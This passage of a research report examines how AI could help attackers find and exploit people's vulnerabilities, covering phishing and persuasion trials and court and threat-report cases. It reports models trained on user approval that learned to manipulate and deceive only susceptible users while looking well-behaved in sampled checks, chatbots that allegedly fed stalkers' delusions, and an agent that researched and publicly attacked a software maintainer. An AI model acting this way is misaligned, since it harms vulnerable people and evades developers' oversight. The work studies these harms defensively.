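Less accurate tools would do even worse. If PARK catches 85% of Parkinson's cases and wrongly flags 25% of other people, then in a group where half have Parkinson's, about 77% of the people it flags would have the disease. In a group where 1 person in 100 has it, that share would fall to about 3%.

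Someone who ran such a test on thousands of strangers' social media accounts would be wrong about most of the people it flagged, as in the first column of the table. An attacker who examines one known person may be closer to the second column, because he can start from what he already suspects. Suppose a man notices that a colleague keeps taking time off for hospital appointments, and thinks there is a one in five chance that she has a particular illness. If the same test flags her, the chance rises to 82%. He still needs the right kind of data about her, and he could be misled by trusting software because its results are worded confidently.

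Attackers can also raise the base rate without AI by choosing a group in which the condition is common, as those who targeted the Epilepsy Foundation's followers did. AI inference would add most for people who never mention their condition but leave clues to it, and the evidence that it works is weakest for these people.

A weak test can wrongly flag many people even when the condition is common. About a quarter of the people in the ChatGPT study had symptoms of depression, but the classifier was still wrong about two thirds of the people it flagged. Sehgal and colleagues concluded that the classifier was not good enough for screening.

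Doctors need a more accurate test than attackers do. With the test in the first column, a doctor would give 495 healthy people a frightening result, order further examinations and perhaps start treating some of them. A fraudster who telephoned everyone the test flagged would reach 90 people with the condition in 585 calls, compared with about six if he called people at random. A test too inaccurate for a clinic could make his calls 15 times as efficient at finding people with the condition. Whether he would make more money depends on whether knowing about the condition makes the fraud more effective.

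How many mistakes an attacker can tolerate depends on what he loses with each one. He loses almost nothing by sending a flashing image to someone without epilepsy. Winning a stranger's trust over weeks of private conversation, as William Melchert-Dinkel did, takes too long to waste on the wrong person. If a blackmailer threatens to reveal an illness that his target doesn't have, the target has a reason to go to the police and nothing to hide from them. The telephone fraudster risks less by calling the 495 people wrongly flagged, and some of them might pay.

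## Does fitting an attack to its target make it work better?

No ethics board would let researchers pressure a suicidal person to test whether details of that person's life made the pressure more effective. Researchers instead send harmless deceptive emails and count the clicks, have AI argue with volunteers about politics, and train models on simulated users. Even the emails can be hard to test. For *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), researchers had AI write deceptive emails using public social media data, but asked study participants how suspicious the emails looked because they thought testing them on their intended targets would raise serious ethical concerns.

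How well the results apply depends on the attack. Clicking a link is similar to the first stage of many frauds, but changing one's opinion about school uniforms is very different from handing over one's savings, and even more different from self-harm.

### Phishing emails

Phishing means sending a deceptive message to get someone to open a link, reveal a password or do something else that helps the attacker. Spear phishing is phishing tailored to the recipient. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested spear phishing on 101 people connected with universities, who thought they had signed up for targeted marketing emails. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups.

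| Email | Tailoring | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, lightly edited | Mentioned a research seminar | 12% |
| Written by human experts | One invitation for the whole group | 54% |
| Written by AI | Based on research into each person | 54% |
| Written by AI, checked by a person | Based on research into each person | 56% |

For the last two groups, an AI agent searched the web for each person and wrote a profile, which was accurate and useful in 88% of cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote an email based on the profile.

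In this trial, the expert email worked as well as the emails tailored to individuals, so tailoring may not explain the jump from 12% to 54%. Everyone in the expert group received the same email, which invited students from any field to apply to work on research projects. The experts could write it knowing only that their audience consisted of students and researchers.

Among recipients who explained their reactions, about 40% in the AI groups said that personalization had made them trust the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group. The AI groups clicked no more often than the expert group, but with about 25 people in each group, every click rate has a margin of error of around 20 percentage points, so the trial could easily have missed a real difference. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) is a journal version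 of the trial with the same click rates, not a test of newer models.

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial on 7,741 staff at a German university, run as part of its regular security training. The researchers' software searched the web for each person's email address and found public information about 4,010 people. Small language models wrote tailored emails to 3,310 of them. A senior researcher wrote to another 100 by hand, spending seven minutes on each. Everyone else received one of two generic emails, a password reset request or a survey invitation.

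The published click rate was about 10% for emails tailored by AI, almost triple the rate of about 4% for generic emails. However, most of the generic emails went to people with no public information, who may use their work email less or have left the university. Czybik and colleagues also sent generic emails to 600 people with public information, who make a fairer comparison. The table gives clicks as a share of the emails delivered to people with public information, and combines the two generic emails.

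| Public information about the recipient | Tailored by AI | Generic |
|---|---|---|
| Least | 12.7% (136 of 1,073) | 5.5% (10 of 183) |
| Medium | 12.1% (128 of 1,062) | 6.6% (12 of 181) |
| Most | 6.3% (66 of 1,042) | 5.5% (10 of 183) |
| All three groups | 10.4% (330 of 3,177) | 5.9% (32 of 547) |

On this comparison, tailoring raised the click rate by a factor of 1.8. (The published 10.0% counts emails sent rather than delivered.)

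Tailoring made almost no difference for the people with the most public information, where one would expect it to matter most. Czybik and colleagues suspect that the models paraphrased more when they had more material, so fewer telling details reached the email. That is possible, but the measured difference was tiny. A typical email reused 17% of the words in a long profile, compared with 18% for shorter ones. These people clicked on generic emails about as often as their colleagues, so they don't seem to have been more careful in general. Perhaps well-known academics receive so many conference invitations that they ignore them.

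The handwritten emails did far better than either kind of AI email, with 24 clicks from 99 people. The researcher used the same information as the models, so the advantage came from choosing what to mention and writing it well. Emails skillfully written by people also got more clicks than AI emails in *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), an earlier trial of untailored emails with 112 people. According to Czybik and colleagues, up to 44% of recipients clicked on emails by GPT-4, and up to 79% on emails that people had written using techniques of psychological manipulation.

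Czybik's team ran small models on its own computers, partly to protect the staff's privacy. A stronger model might come closer to the researcher's 24%. The staff also knew that phishing training was coming, which probably lowered every click rate. The university's spam filter let all the emails through, which real attackers can't count on.

A more serious problem for the comparison is that the tailored emails were mostly about academic matters, such as conferences and collaborations, while the generic ones were about a password and a survey. Heiding's experts had already shown that a generic research invitation can work very well on academics. Nobody sent the German staff such an invitation, so some of the apparent gain from tailoring may have come from a more attractive subject.

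In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) tested phishing emails with four levels of personal detail. They recruited 180 American workers, asked them about their jobs, and had GPT-4o write eight emails to each. Participants said they would open the link in 31.9% of the emails that mentioned only their workplace. Adding their name and job title raised this to 36.4%, and adding their duties made almost no difference (36.3%). Adding a colleague's name and a project they shared raised it to 43.0%.

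Tailoring may also delay discovery. Among participants who would not open the link, the share who would report the email fell from 37% at the first level of detail to 28% at the fourth.

The participants knew that the emails were fake, so these figures measure what people say they would do. They had also supplied the details themselves, whereas a stranger would have to find out about the colleague and the project. Mistakes made the emails less convincing. One participant became suspicious because an email mentioned lesson plans, which were not part of their job.

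Tailoring helped in these trials, but less than the headline figures suggest, and a generic message on a well-chosen subject could provide much of the benefit. All the trials used models from early 2025 or before, so the gains from tailoring could be larger now.

Fraudsters already target older people. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent one to three AI-written emails to each of 108 volunteers from two seniors' organizations in California. Twelve people (11%) clicked on a link, so about 4.5% of the 268 emails succeeded. The model wrote for older people in general, for example by offering free coffee at a charity event, and did no research on individuals.

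The trial had no younger participants and no emails aimed at people of all ages, so it cannot show whether older people are easier to deceive or whether tailoring the emails to them helped. The 11% is much lower than the 54% among students and researchers, but the emails were different, and these volunteers knew they were in a study about emails. One person who clicked, an 85-year-old retired physician, had recently almost lost money in a real phishing scam, but his bank declined the transaction. Even a scam that gets well past the first click can therefore fail before it does any damage.

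### Arguments about politics

Some attackers need only a click, but many need to change what a person believes or wants. The closest experiments are on political persuasion, and the two best-known ones seem to have conflicting results.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate questions online, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side against either GPT-4 or another person. Half the opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition on a five-point scale before and after the debate.

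GPT-4 with the personal facts raised the odds that a participant would move towards the opponent's view by 81.2%, compared with a human opponent who had no personal facts. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) This figure combines the effect of using GPT-4 with the effect of the facts. GPT-4 without the facts raised the odds by 21.9%, which could be chance. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives about 1.49, so adding the facts raised the odds by about 49%.

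The original paper called that gain statistically significant. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) reported in *Author Correction* that they had made a calculation error and the gain was not significant. The plausible range runs from a fall of 2.9% to a rise of 127.6%. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), published a month after the correction, wrongly cites the 81.2% as the gain over a persuader without personal data.

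In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. They told some models what a participant already thought about the issue and why. In some versions, they also used nine other facts about the participant, such as age and party, to train the model or choose its replies. On average, using personal information moved opinions an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no method added more than one point.

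Other changes had larger effects than personalization. Telling a model to provide many facts and pieces of evidence moved opinions 2.29 points more than simply telling it to be persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after they learned to predict text. The average conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points, so personal information accounted for about a twentieth of the effect.

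The two results may not conflict. Salvi's range is wide enough to include both no effect and a very large one. The measures also differ, and a 49% rise in odds can't be converted directly into points on a 100-point scale.

If the difference is real, the format might explain it. In Salvi's debates, GPT-4 had three turns and was told to write only one or two sentences in each, so knowing about the listener may have helped it choose the best argument. Hackenburg's conversations lasted nine minutes on average. In a longer conversation, a model can make many arguments and learn about the person from the replies, so even the models without personal information could tailor what they wrote. If so, Hackenburg's experiment measured the added effect of giving a model personal information in advance, which may be much smaller than the full effect of tailoring. Such information might also add less for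 a fraudster who talks to his victims, since he too can learn about them from their replies.

In an earlier experiment, *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, GPT-4's tailored messages were no more persuasive than its generic ones, however many personal facts it had. Those facts should have helped it more than they would help a model in a conversation, because it wrote a single message and could not learn from replies. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) warned against concluding from their experiment that tailoring doesn't work, and suggested that better models might benefit from it.

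Their critics, Teeny and Matz, think the experiment tailored its messages to the wrong facts about people. According to *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), they argue that tailoring to someone's age or opinions should not help if those matter little to that person, and that personality or moral values would work better. Some support comes from experiments by Matz and colleagues, cited in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), in which messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones.

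The argument matters for personalized harm targeting because a vulnerability is often something that preoccupies the person. A recent widow, for example, probably thinks about her husband's death far more than about her age group. Neither Salvi's nor Hackenburg's team gave a model that kind of fact.

Combining the existing studies does not settle the question. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found AI and humans about equally persuasive. Only one of its 12 comparisons, from Salvi's experiment, involved personal details. Advertising researchers have more data. *How persuasive is personalized advertising?* (Yeo, Chu and Li, 2025) reviewed 53 experiments and found that personalized advertisements generally worked better than generic ones. *Sensed but Not Told* (November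 2026) still described the findings on tailoring by language models as divided.

Tailoring a message to the wrong facts can be worse than not tailoring it. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), tailored appeals for donations raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in another. Appeals tailored to someone else's characteristics did worse than generic ones in both. An attacker who infers a target's characteristics therefore risks weakening the message, especially when guessing at feelings, which models often misjudged in the teenagers' private messages.

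### Models that learn whom to manipulate

An attacker can also gain by choosing whom to approach. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed that a model can learn to do this without anyone asking it to. They trained models with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different responses and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. The reward was user approval, similar to a thumbs-up, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive users to get it.

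In some runs, only 2% of the users were open to manipulation. The models learned to recognize and manipulate these users while behaving properly with everyone else. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations would see mostly good behaviour.

The users were simulated. The researchers had decided which of them could be manipulated, and the models could identify those users from the conversation. The experiment is good evidence that training can produce this behaviour when susceptible users are recognizable. It doesn't show how easily a model could recognize real ones, who may hide their distress or express it in the same words as people who are joking. The experiment also didn't involve an attacker, but someone running a fraud could reward a model for payments instead of approval.

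Hackenburg and colleagues later did something similar with real people's reactions, though not to test Williams and Carroll's result. They used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict which replies would change a participant's opinion. The persuading model then produced 12 or more replies at each turn, and the second model picked the most promising. This made open-weight models 2.32 points more persuasive. Also giving the second model participants' personal information added less than a point.

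That small gain is an average over everyone, so it doesn't rule out a large effect on a small minority, and attackers would be looking for that minority. Suppose that personal information made a model 20 points more persuasive with 2% of people and no more persuasive with the rest. The average gain would be 0.4 points, almost exactly what Hackenburg and colleagues found. Nothing suggests that their gain actually came from so few people.

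### Harms that depend on a single fact

The experiments on opinions don't apply to attacks that involve no persuasion, such as the image sent to Kurt Eichenwald. The harm it could do depended only on his epilepsy, so knowing more about him would not have made it more dangerous.

Fitting such an attack to its target makes it much more effective. Based on the figures given earlier for photosensitive epilepsy, a flashing image would endanger about 100 times as many people in a group with epilepsy as in an ordinary group of the same size. The gain was much smaller in the German phishing trial, where even the handwritten emails got only about four times as many clicks as generic ones sent to comparable people.

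Similarly, a man who finds out where his former wife is hiding doesn't need to write persuasively to harm her. For harms like these, the risk from AI depends mainly on whether it can find the information.

Fraud falls in between. Knowing that a woman's husband has died helps a swindler invent a plausible debt, but he still has to persuade her to pay it. The phishing trials apply best to this kind of attack because they also test false stories fitted to a person's circumstances. But they only measure whether people click, and a fraud victim has more time to become suspicious before sending money.

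### Sustained pressure on people in crisis

Blackmail, harassment and encouragement to self-harm can continue for weeks, and the victim may already be desperate. Average effects measured in healthy volunteers could understate how strongly tailored pressure affects such a victim.

The experiments may understate what an attacker could do, partly because they were short. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than a 200-word message from the same model, and that over a third of the effect remained a month later. An attacker who writes every day has many chances to add to the effect and to learn what upsets the victim. He can also abandon anyone who doesn't respond, whereas researchers have to count everyone. William Melchert-Dinkel looked for victims in forums for suicidal people, who are very different from people who take paid surveys.

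*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) is the closest experiment on longer contact. Participants chatted for a week with an AI agent or a human operator without knowing which was which. The AI won more trust, and 46% complied with its request, compared with 18% for the human operators. This shows that a model can keep up a deceptive relationship for days. But the study had only 22 participants and didn't test whether tailored messages work better than generic ones.

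The experiments may also overstate the danger. Volunteers lose nothing when they move a slider from 40 to 50, but someone under pressure to send money or hurt themselves has a great deal to lose. Salvi's team could not confirm that GPT-4 with personal facts was more persuasive than a human on the topics people felt most strongly about. Hackenburg and colleagues found that telling one model to make up information did not make it more persuasive.

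How much a message changes people's opinions may be a poor guide to how much it changes their behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points, but the versions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures.

Even if people in crisis are much easier to harm, tailoring may not add much, because crude abuse from a stranger could also be dangerous to someone who is thinking about suicide. Melchert-Dinkel seems to have reused much the same false story, which suited suicidal people in general, just as the experts' invitation suited students and researchers in general. His case is evidence that an attacker can do terrible harm once he has found someone in crisis, but much weaker evidence that he needed to know anything else about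 them.

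## What have offenders done with AI so far?

Evidence of real misuse comes mainly from court papers, which mostly cover individuals, and from threat reports, in which AI companies describe users they have banned, mostly organised groups. In both kinds of case, AI could have helped at any of the five steps. It might encourage someone who is forming an intention to harm, help them find the victim or learn a vulnerability, or produce the messages and images they use to reach and hurt the victim.

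### Doe v. OpenAI

On April 9, 2026, a San Francisco woman sued OpenAI under the name Jane Doe. *Complaint* (2026), filed by her lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that ChatGPT helped her former partner stalk her. He is a 53-year-old Silicon Valley entrepreneur. The complaint does not name him, and he is not a defendant. All the details it gives about him and OpenAI are allegations.

The man used GPT-4o heavily for months and came to believe that he had cured sleep apnea and that powerful people were watching him. Doe alleges that the model's answers supported both beliefs. When she urged him in July 2025 to see a mental health professional, he replied that ChatGPT now scored him "as a level 10 in sanity".

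After Doe ended the relationship, her former partner used GPT-4o to analyse it. The output included dozens of documents that looked like clinical assessments of her. One gave him a "Final Integrity Score" of 96% and her 26%. Several cited a clinical referencing style that does not exist. He sent the reports to her family, friends, colleagues and clients. Doe also alleges that he disclosed her private medical information, contacted her former employers and had ChatGPT put a threatening message into code before he sent it to her family.

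If these allegations are true, AI helped with the first of the five steps by strengthening his belief that Doe had wronged him, and with the last by producing material to humiliate and frighten her. He had little need of it for the three steps in between because he had been her partner. Her lawyers do not allege that he got the medical information from ChatGPT.

OpenAI had several chances to notice him. On August 28, 2025, its automated system deactivated his account for activity it classified as "Mass Casualty Weapons". He appealed, and OpenAI upheld the decision the same day. The next day it restored the account and apologized. Doe's lawyers attribute the reversal to a human reviewer. He then complained to OpenAI's safety team that he still didn't have his paid subscription, and included a link to one of the reports, which gave Doe's full name.

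Doe wrote to OpenAI herself on November 13. She identified the man as her stalker, described the reports and asked for a permanent ban. OpenAI replied the next day, calling her account "extremely serious and troubling" and promising a careful review. She heard nothing more and saw no sign that OpenAI had acted.

His messages became more threatening over the following weeks. Police arrested him in January 2026, and he faced four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him incompetent to stand trial and committed him to a mental health facility. It then ordered his release on April 8 because the state had taken too long to move him there. Doe says she twice considered suicide.

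Doe had not seen his chat logs when she sued, so her lawyers relied on the reports, his own descriptions of his conversations, and emails to OpenAI on which he had secretly copied her. These show what the model wrote about her, but seldom what he had typed to get it. We therefore can't tell from them whether GPT-4o turned him against Doe or helped him express hostility he already felt in a more professional form. The difference matters because AI affected his intention only in the first case.

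The lawyers allege that when the reviewer restored the account, it contained conversations titled "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation". But they know the titles from a screenshot that the man sent to Doe around September 25, about four weeks after the account was restored, so the conversations may not have existed at the time of the review.

The second title may also be less sinister than it sounds. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026), law professor Eugene Volokh guesses that it refers to the man's theory that sleep apnea in pregnant women suffocates the fetus. The complaint's list of the man's files supports this, since one has almost exactly that title. The same theory may have set off the weapons flag, which would help explain OpenAI's reversal but not the silence after Doe's report in November.

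Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports the first ruling, in which Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI on April 13 to keep the account suspended until a May 6 hearing on a longer injunction and to give Doe's lawyers the chat logs by April 17. According to OpenAI, nobody had told it about the problem before April 8, and it blocked the man's access that same day. That is hard to reconcile with the report Doe says she sent five months earlier.

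Doe had asked for more in her *Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026). She wanted OpenAI to make sure the man had no new accounts, tell her if he tried to use ChatGPT again, and warn other potential victims named in his logs. Volokh objected that the man was not a party to the case and had no chance to defend his right to speak and receive information. Kahn issued a temporary order and did not decide whether Doe's allegations are true. The question about intention could be resolved if the logs come out in evidence.

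Doe's lawyers have an interest in emphasizing ChatGPT's role, because a product defect claim is stronger if the product caused the man's delusions than if it only typed up his accusations. Their firm says it also brought the first wrongful death suit against OpenAI, over a teenager's suicide (Edelson PC, 2026). OpenAI told reporters that it had continued to strengthen ChatGPT's responses "in sensitive moments" with help from clinicians, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*.

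A newer lawsuit makes a similar claim about a North Carolina woman. According to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, the suit alleges that ChatGPT fed her delusions that her husband was abusive, then produced a "personalized plan" for killing him. If this is true, ChatGPT both encouraged her and helped her plan. But she would have known her husband's habits, so the plan could have been personalized without the model inferring anything about him.

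### Stalkers who pleaded guilty

Brett Dadig, a 31-year-old from the Pittsburgh area, pleaded guilty in March 2026 to 11 counts of cyberstalking, interstate stalking and interstate threats. *Whitehall Borough Resident Pleads Guilty to 11 Counts of Cyberstalking* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2026) describes how he harassed 11 women from five states between May and November 2025. Several worked at gyms. He followed some of them, came to their homes and workplaces, and posted their names, pictures and locations. When gyms banned him or people reported him to the police in one city, he moved to another.

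Dadig called ChatGPT his "therapist" and "best friend", according to Court Watch's *ChatGPT Told a Violent Stalker to Embrace the Haters, Indictment Says*. According to the indictment, it encouraged him to continue his threatening podcast and to visit more gyms to meet women. The gym advice might have helped him find victims, but it only suggested a kind of place to look, similar to the 2019 Twitter attackers' choice of a hashtag. There is no sign that he used AI to investigate any of the women.

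The claim that ChatGPT encouraged Dadig comes from Dadig himself, according to Ward's *Indictment says accused cyberstalker blames ChatGPT for condoning behavior*. A man facing prison has a reason to share the blame with a chatbot, although he might also have boasted about its approval before his arrest. His guilty plea is good evidence that he stalked the women, but much weaker evidence of what ChatGPT wrote. Prosecutors accused him of "weaponizing modern technology" when they first announced the 14-count indictment in the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Whitehall Borough Resident Charged with Cyberstalking, Interstate Stalking and Threats* (2025), but the technology he used was mostly a telephone, a podcast and social media.

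Dadig's lawyer told the court that Dadig had been severely mentally ill at the time. TribLive reported that he had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder and had been in hospital three times that fall. The sentencing guideline range was 41 to 51 months in prison, and the judge set sentencing for July 9, 2026. Dadig's case and the one in Doe's lawsuit resemble those that worried threat assessors, in which a chatbot encourages an existing fixation. But both men were ill, and neither case shows what they would have done without a chatbot.

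Other stalkers used AI to generate content. James Strahler, of Columbus, Ohio, pleaded guilty to a campaign of threats and sexually explicit images, some real and some AI-generated. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material* describes him as the first person convicted under the Take It Down Act, a federal law against publishing intimate images of people without their consent. He had more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based models on his phone. Because his activity was spread over so many services, each company could have seen only a small part of it.

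In Massachusetts, James Florence agreed in early 2025 to plead guilty to cyberstalking a university professor and other women. Prosecutors said that he had given the professor's home address and other personal details to chatbots on role-playing sites, which then impersonated her and invited strangers to her home. AI served the fourth step in an unusual way, because it could bring other people to her door while Florence stayed away. Her vulnerability was situational, since anyone who knew the address could turn up there, and the chatbots had it only because Florence had supplied it.

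### An agent that attacked a software maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh by name after he rejected code it had submitted to Matplotlib, a free program for drawing graphs that he helps maintain as a volunteer. According to Shambaugh, the agent had first gone through his past contributions to support an accusation of hypocrisy, and the post attributed the rejection to insecurity.

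The agent did not need to deanonymize him because he worked under his own name. It carried out a crude version of the third step by searching his record for something to use against him, then wrote and published the attack. Its claim about insecurity was a guess about his state of mind, and language models did badly at judging states of mind from the teenagers' messages. A blog post about rejected code was unlikely to ruin anyone, but the same procedure could do much more damage to someone whose old posts contain a secret.

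It is unclear who, if anyone, intended the attack. An anonymous person who claimed to be running the agent denied telling it to write the post. If that is true, the attack began with an operator's carelessness rather than the usual grudge, but the denial could also be a convenient excuse.

### Chinese "cyber special operations"

The largest operation on record is known mostly from status reports that one user asked ChatGPT to edit. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes the user as linked to Chinese law enforcement. The reports covered what the user called "cyber special operations", a long campaign to silence critics of the Chinese Communist Party at home and abroad.

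The user claimed that 300 people worked on these operations in one province and that other provinces had similar teams. They ran thousands of fake accounts and had more than 100 tactics to choose from. Some of the tactics are fairly clear examples of personalized harm targeting. The teams profiled dissidents, pressured their families and, in the user's account, targeted their mental health. They published sensitive personal information about more than 20 dissidents on a website to frighten them. Operators also posed as US immigration officials to warn one dissident about their public statements, and forged documents from a US county court to try to get a social media platform to remove content.

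OpenAI could not confirm many of these claims, but its investigators found public evidence that matched some of them. For example, the user described spreading a false report that the dissident Jie Lijian had died, with an obituary and pictures of a gravestone. Voice of America's Chinese service had reported on such a rumour in 2023. The investigators also found the website containing the dissidents' personal information. OpenAI had linked that website to a Chinese influence operation in 2024.

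AI's contribution is harder to establish. OpenAI's model seems to have done little beyond editing. In October 2025 the user asked it to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. About two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a report on the campaign, which had evidently gone ahead. The posts the investigators found did not appear to come from OpenAI's models.

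The status reports said that the teams systematically used AI to monitor and profile people, translate and write. Most of the models were Chinese ones, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, that the teams ran on their own computers. The user's claim about profiling is the only sign in the case that AI helped anyone learn a vulnerability, and the reports were presumably meant to impress superiors. The user gave no example of a model discovering something about a dissident that the police did not already know. Chinese police also have informants, interrogations and files, so public text is probably not their best source.

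Some of the tactics did not depend on recent AI. In 2023 the US Justice Department accused Chinese officers of harassing dissidents in the United States with fake accounts, hacked livestreams and published personal details. The false death notices appeared the same year, well before DeepSeek released R1.

The results varied widely. In one report, the operators counted more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of the posts, or under 0.3%, received more than 300 shares or comments. But the operators also claimed that some dissidents had posted less or given up entirely. OpenAI found that X had restricted the account of one target, Hui Bo, and that searches for his name returned impostors. Counting shares can miss the harm in such a campaign, because a post that nobody shares may still frighten its target.

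OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two more groups of accounts that probably operated from China. Most of their work was mass propaganda about American data centers, technology policy and tariffs. But one group also targeted an individual, Li Ying, a dissident known online as "Teacher Li", whom the earlier operations had targeted too. The group asked ChatGPT for publicly available information about him and for short insults to post at his team's account. The models refused to write personal attacks.

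Someone in the second group asked for help designing a system that would monitor what "key persons" wrote on social media, download their videos for analysis and send warnings about them. The model gave general advice on storing data but none on collecting it. The system would have profiled people on a large scale, but the request was only for a design, which is far from a working system. Most of the posts that OpenAI traced to the two groups got little or no response.

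OpenAI also banned accounts, probably based in mainland China, whose users posed as a consulting firm to approach US officials and policy analysts. They asked the model about American broadcasters' past interviews and interests. In one case, they uploaded screenshots of a person's LinkedIn profile and had the model tailor an invitation to it. The emails flattered their intended recipients and offered well-paid work, an approach that OpenAI's investigators compared to recruitment by a foreign intelligence service. The investigators could not tell whether the users sent the emails. The Chinese cases do not necessarily represent all state activity.

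### Scams that sort their victims

Criminal groups have used AI more directly to take people's money. OpenAI's February report describes a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, that targeted Indonesian men with advertisements for a dating service. Men who responded talked first to an AI chatbot posing as a receptionist, then to human workers who used ChatGPT to write and translate affectionate or threatening messages. The workers kept inventing reasons for payment until a victim had no money left to send.

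The scammers assigned each victim a "kill" value, meaning the sum they expected to take in a final payment, and ChatGPT put the figures into daily reports. This looks like AI calculating how much pressure each person could bear, but the scammers had worked out the values themselves. The model did the clerical work. In one letter they demanded 20.5 million rupiah, or roughly $1,200. (OpenAI's report converts this to $12,000, apparently by misplacing a zero.)

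A second group, probably also in Cambodia, exploited people who had already lost money to fraud. They posed as law firms and as the FBI's center for reporting internet crime, and offered to recover the victims' losses for a fee. They used ChatGPT to write advertisements and forge lawyers' credentials, but mostly to translate messages and give them a lawyer's tone. The FBI warned that the scam exploited victims' distress and their wish to recover their losses quickly, and that it particularly targeted the elderly.

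The recovery scam fits the definition of personalized harm targeting better than the romance scam does, because a recent loss makes its offer attractive. But the scammers did not have to work out who had suffered a loss, because they advertised a recovery service and fraud victims came to them. A forum for suicidal people similarly let William Melchert-Dinkel find vulnerable people without researching them.

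In both scams, workers used AI in the fourth and fifth steps, to help them reach people in a language they did not speak well and keep up the pressure. Translation widens the choice of victims, so a group that works in Chinese can defraud both Indonesians and Americans from the same building.

The size of both operations is uncertain. The romance scammers' messages suggest they were dealing with hundreds of people at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day, and the recovery scammers' messages suggest losses of thousands of dollars per victim. OpenAI could not verify either claim. Scammers may exaggerate to their managers, but they also have reasons to keep accurate accounts because they pay staff from the proceeds.

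### Whether AI content was decisive

OpenAI concluded that AI-generated content alone did not appear to determine how well these operations did. Its best evidence comes from a Russian propaganda network that generated seven tweets with a single prompt. Investigators found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most viewed tweet had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. Because the same prompt produced both tweets, audience size explains the difference much better than the writing does.

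OpenAI similarly credited targeted advertising in the romance scam. The scammers selected victims by personal characteristics, targeting men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining, but they did so with tools that social media companies have sold to advertisers for years.

This judgement applies less well to attacks on one person. Follower counts matter to a propagandist, but Doe's stalker needed only the email addresses of people who knew her. His reports could harm her by convincing a few dozen readers, so the writing may have mattered more than the size of the audience. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in concluding that its product made little difference, but the figures for the tweets are still persuasive because anyone can compare the six accounts.

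### Profiles from stolen browsing data

Anthropic's threat report of August 2025 contains the clearest example of AI profiling people from private records. A Russian-speaking user gave Claude, Anthropic's model, data that malware had stolen from people's computers, including their browsing histories. Claude sorted the websites and used them to build a profile of each victim's behaviour.

This is the third step, and unlike most of the other cases it involves facts that the victims had not published. Browsing records can reveal that someone is reading about a diagnosis, a divorce or a debt months before they tell anyone. A model can read thousands of stolen records, which a criminal would struggle to do alone. But the hard part was stealing the data, and the malware did that without Claude's help. The profiles also show only what an attacker could have known, not that he used it to blackmail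 or defraud anybody.

The same report describes a criminal who used Claude to break into at least 17 organisations. Claude analysed their stolen financial records to help decide how much ransom to demand. This wasn't personalized harm targeting, because the victims were organisations, but Claude was doing a calculation that the romance scammers in Cambodia had done themselves. A criminal could use it in the same way on a person's bank statements.

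### Has AI uncovered hidden vulnerabilities?

On a first reading, most of these offenders appear to have used AI for writing or encouragement, and few to find out something hidden about a victim. The table separates these uses. "None known" means only that the published accounts describe no such use.

| Case | Encouragement | Facts about the target | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doe's former partner (alleged) | Yes | None known | Clinical-looking reports, a coded threat |
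| Dadig | By his own account | None known | None known |
| Strahler | None known | None known | Explicit images |
| Florence | None known | None known | Chatbots posing as the victim |
| Agent that attacked Shambaugh | Unclear | Searched his public record | A blog post |
| "Cyber special operations" | None known | Profiling, by the user's account | Posts, by the user's account |
| Harassment of Li Ying | None known | Asked for public information | Model refused personal attacks |
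| Fake consulting firm | None known | Asked about public interviews and interests | Tailored emails |
| Romance scam | None known | None known | Advertisements, chat, translation |
| Recovery scam | None known | None known | Advertisements, false credentials, translation |
| Stolen browsing data | None known | Profiled victims from private records | None known |

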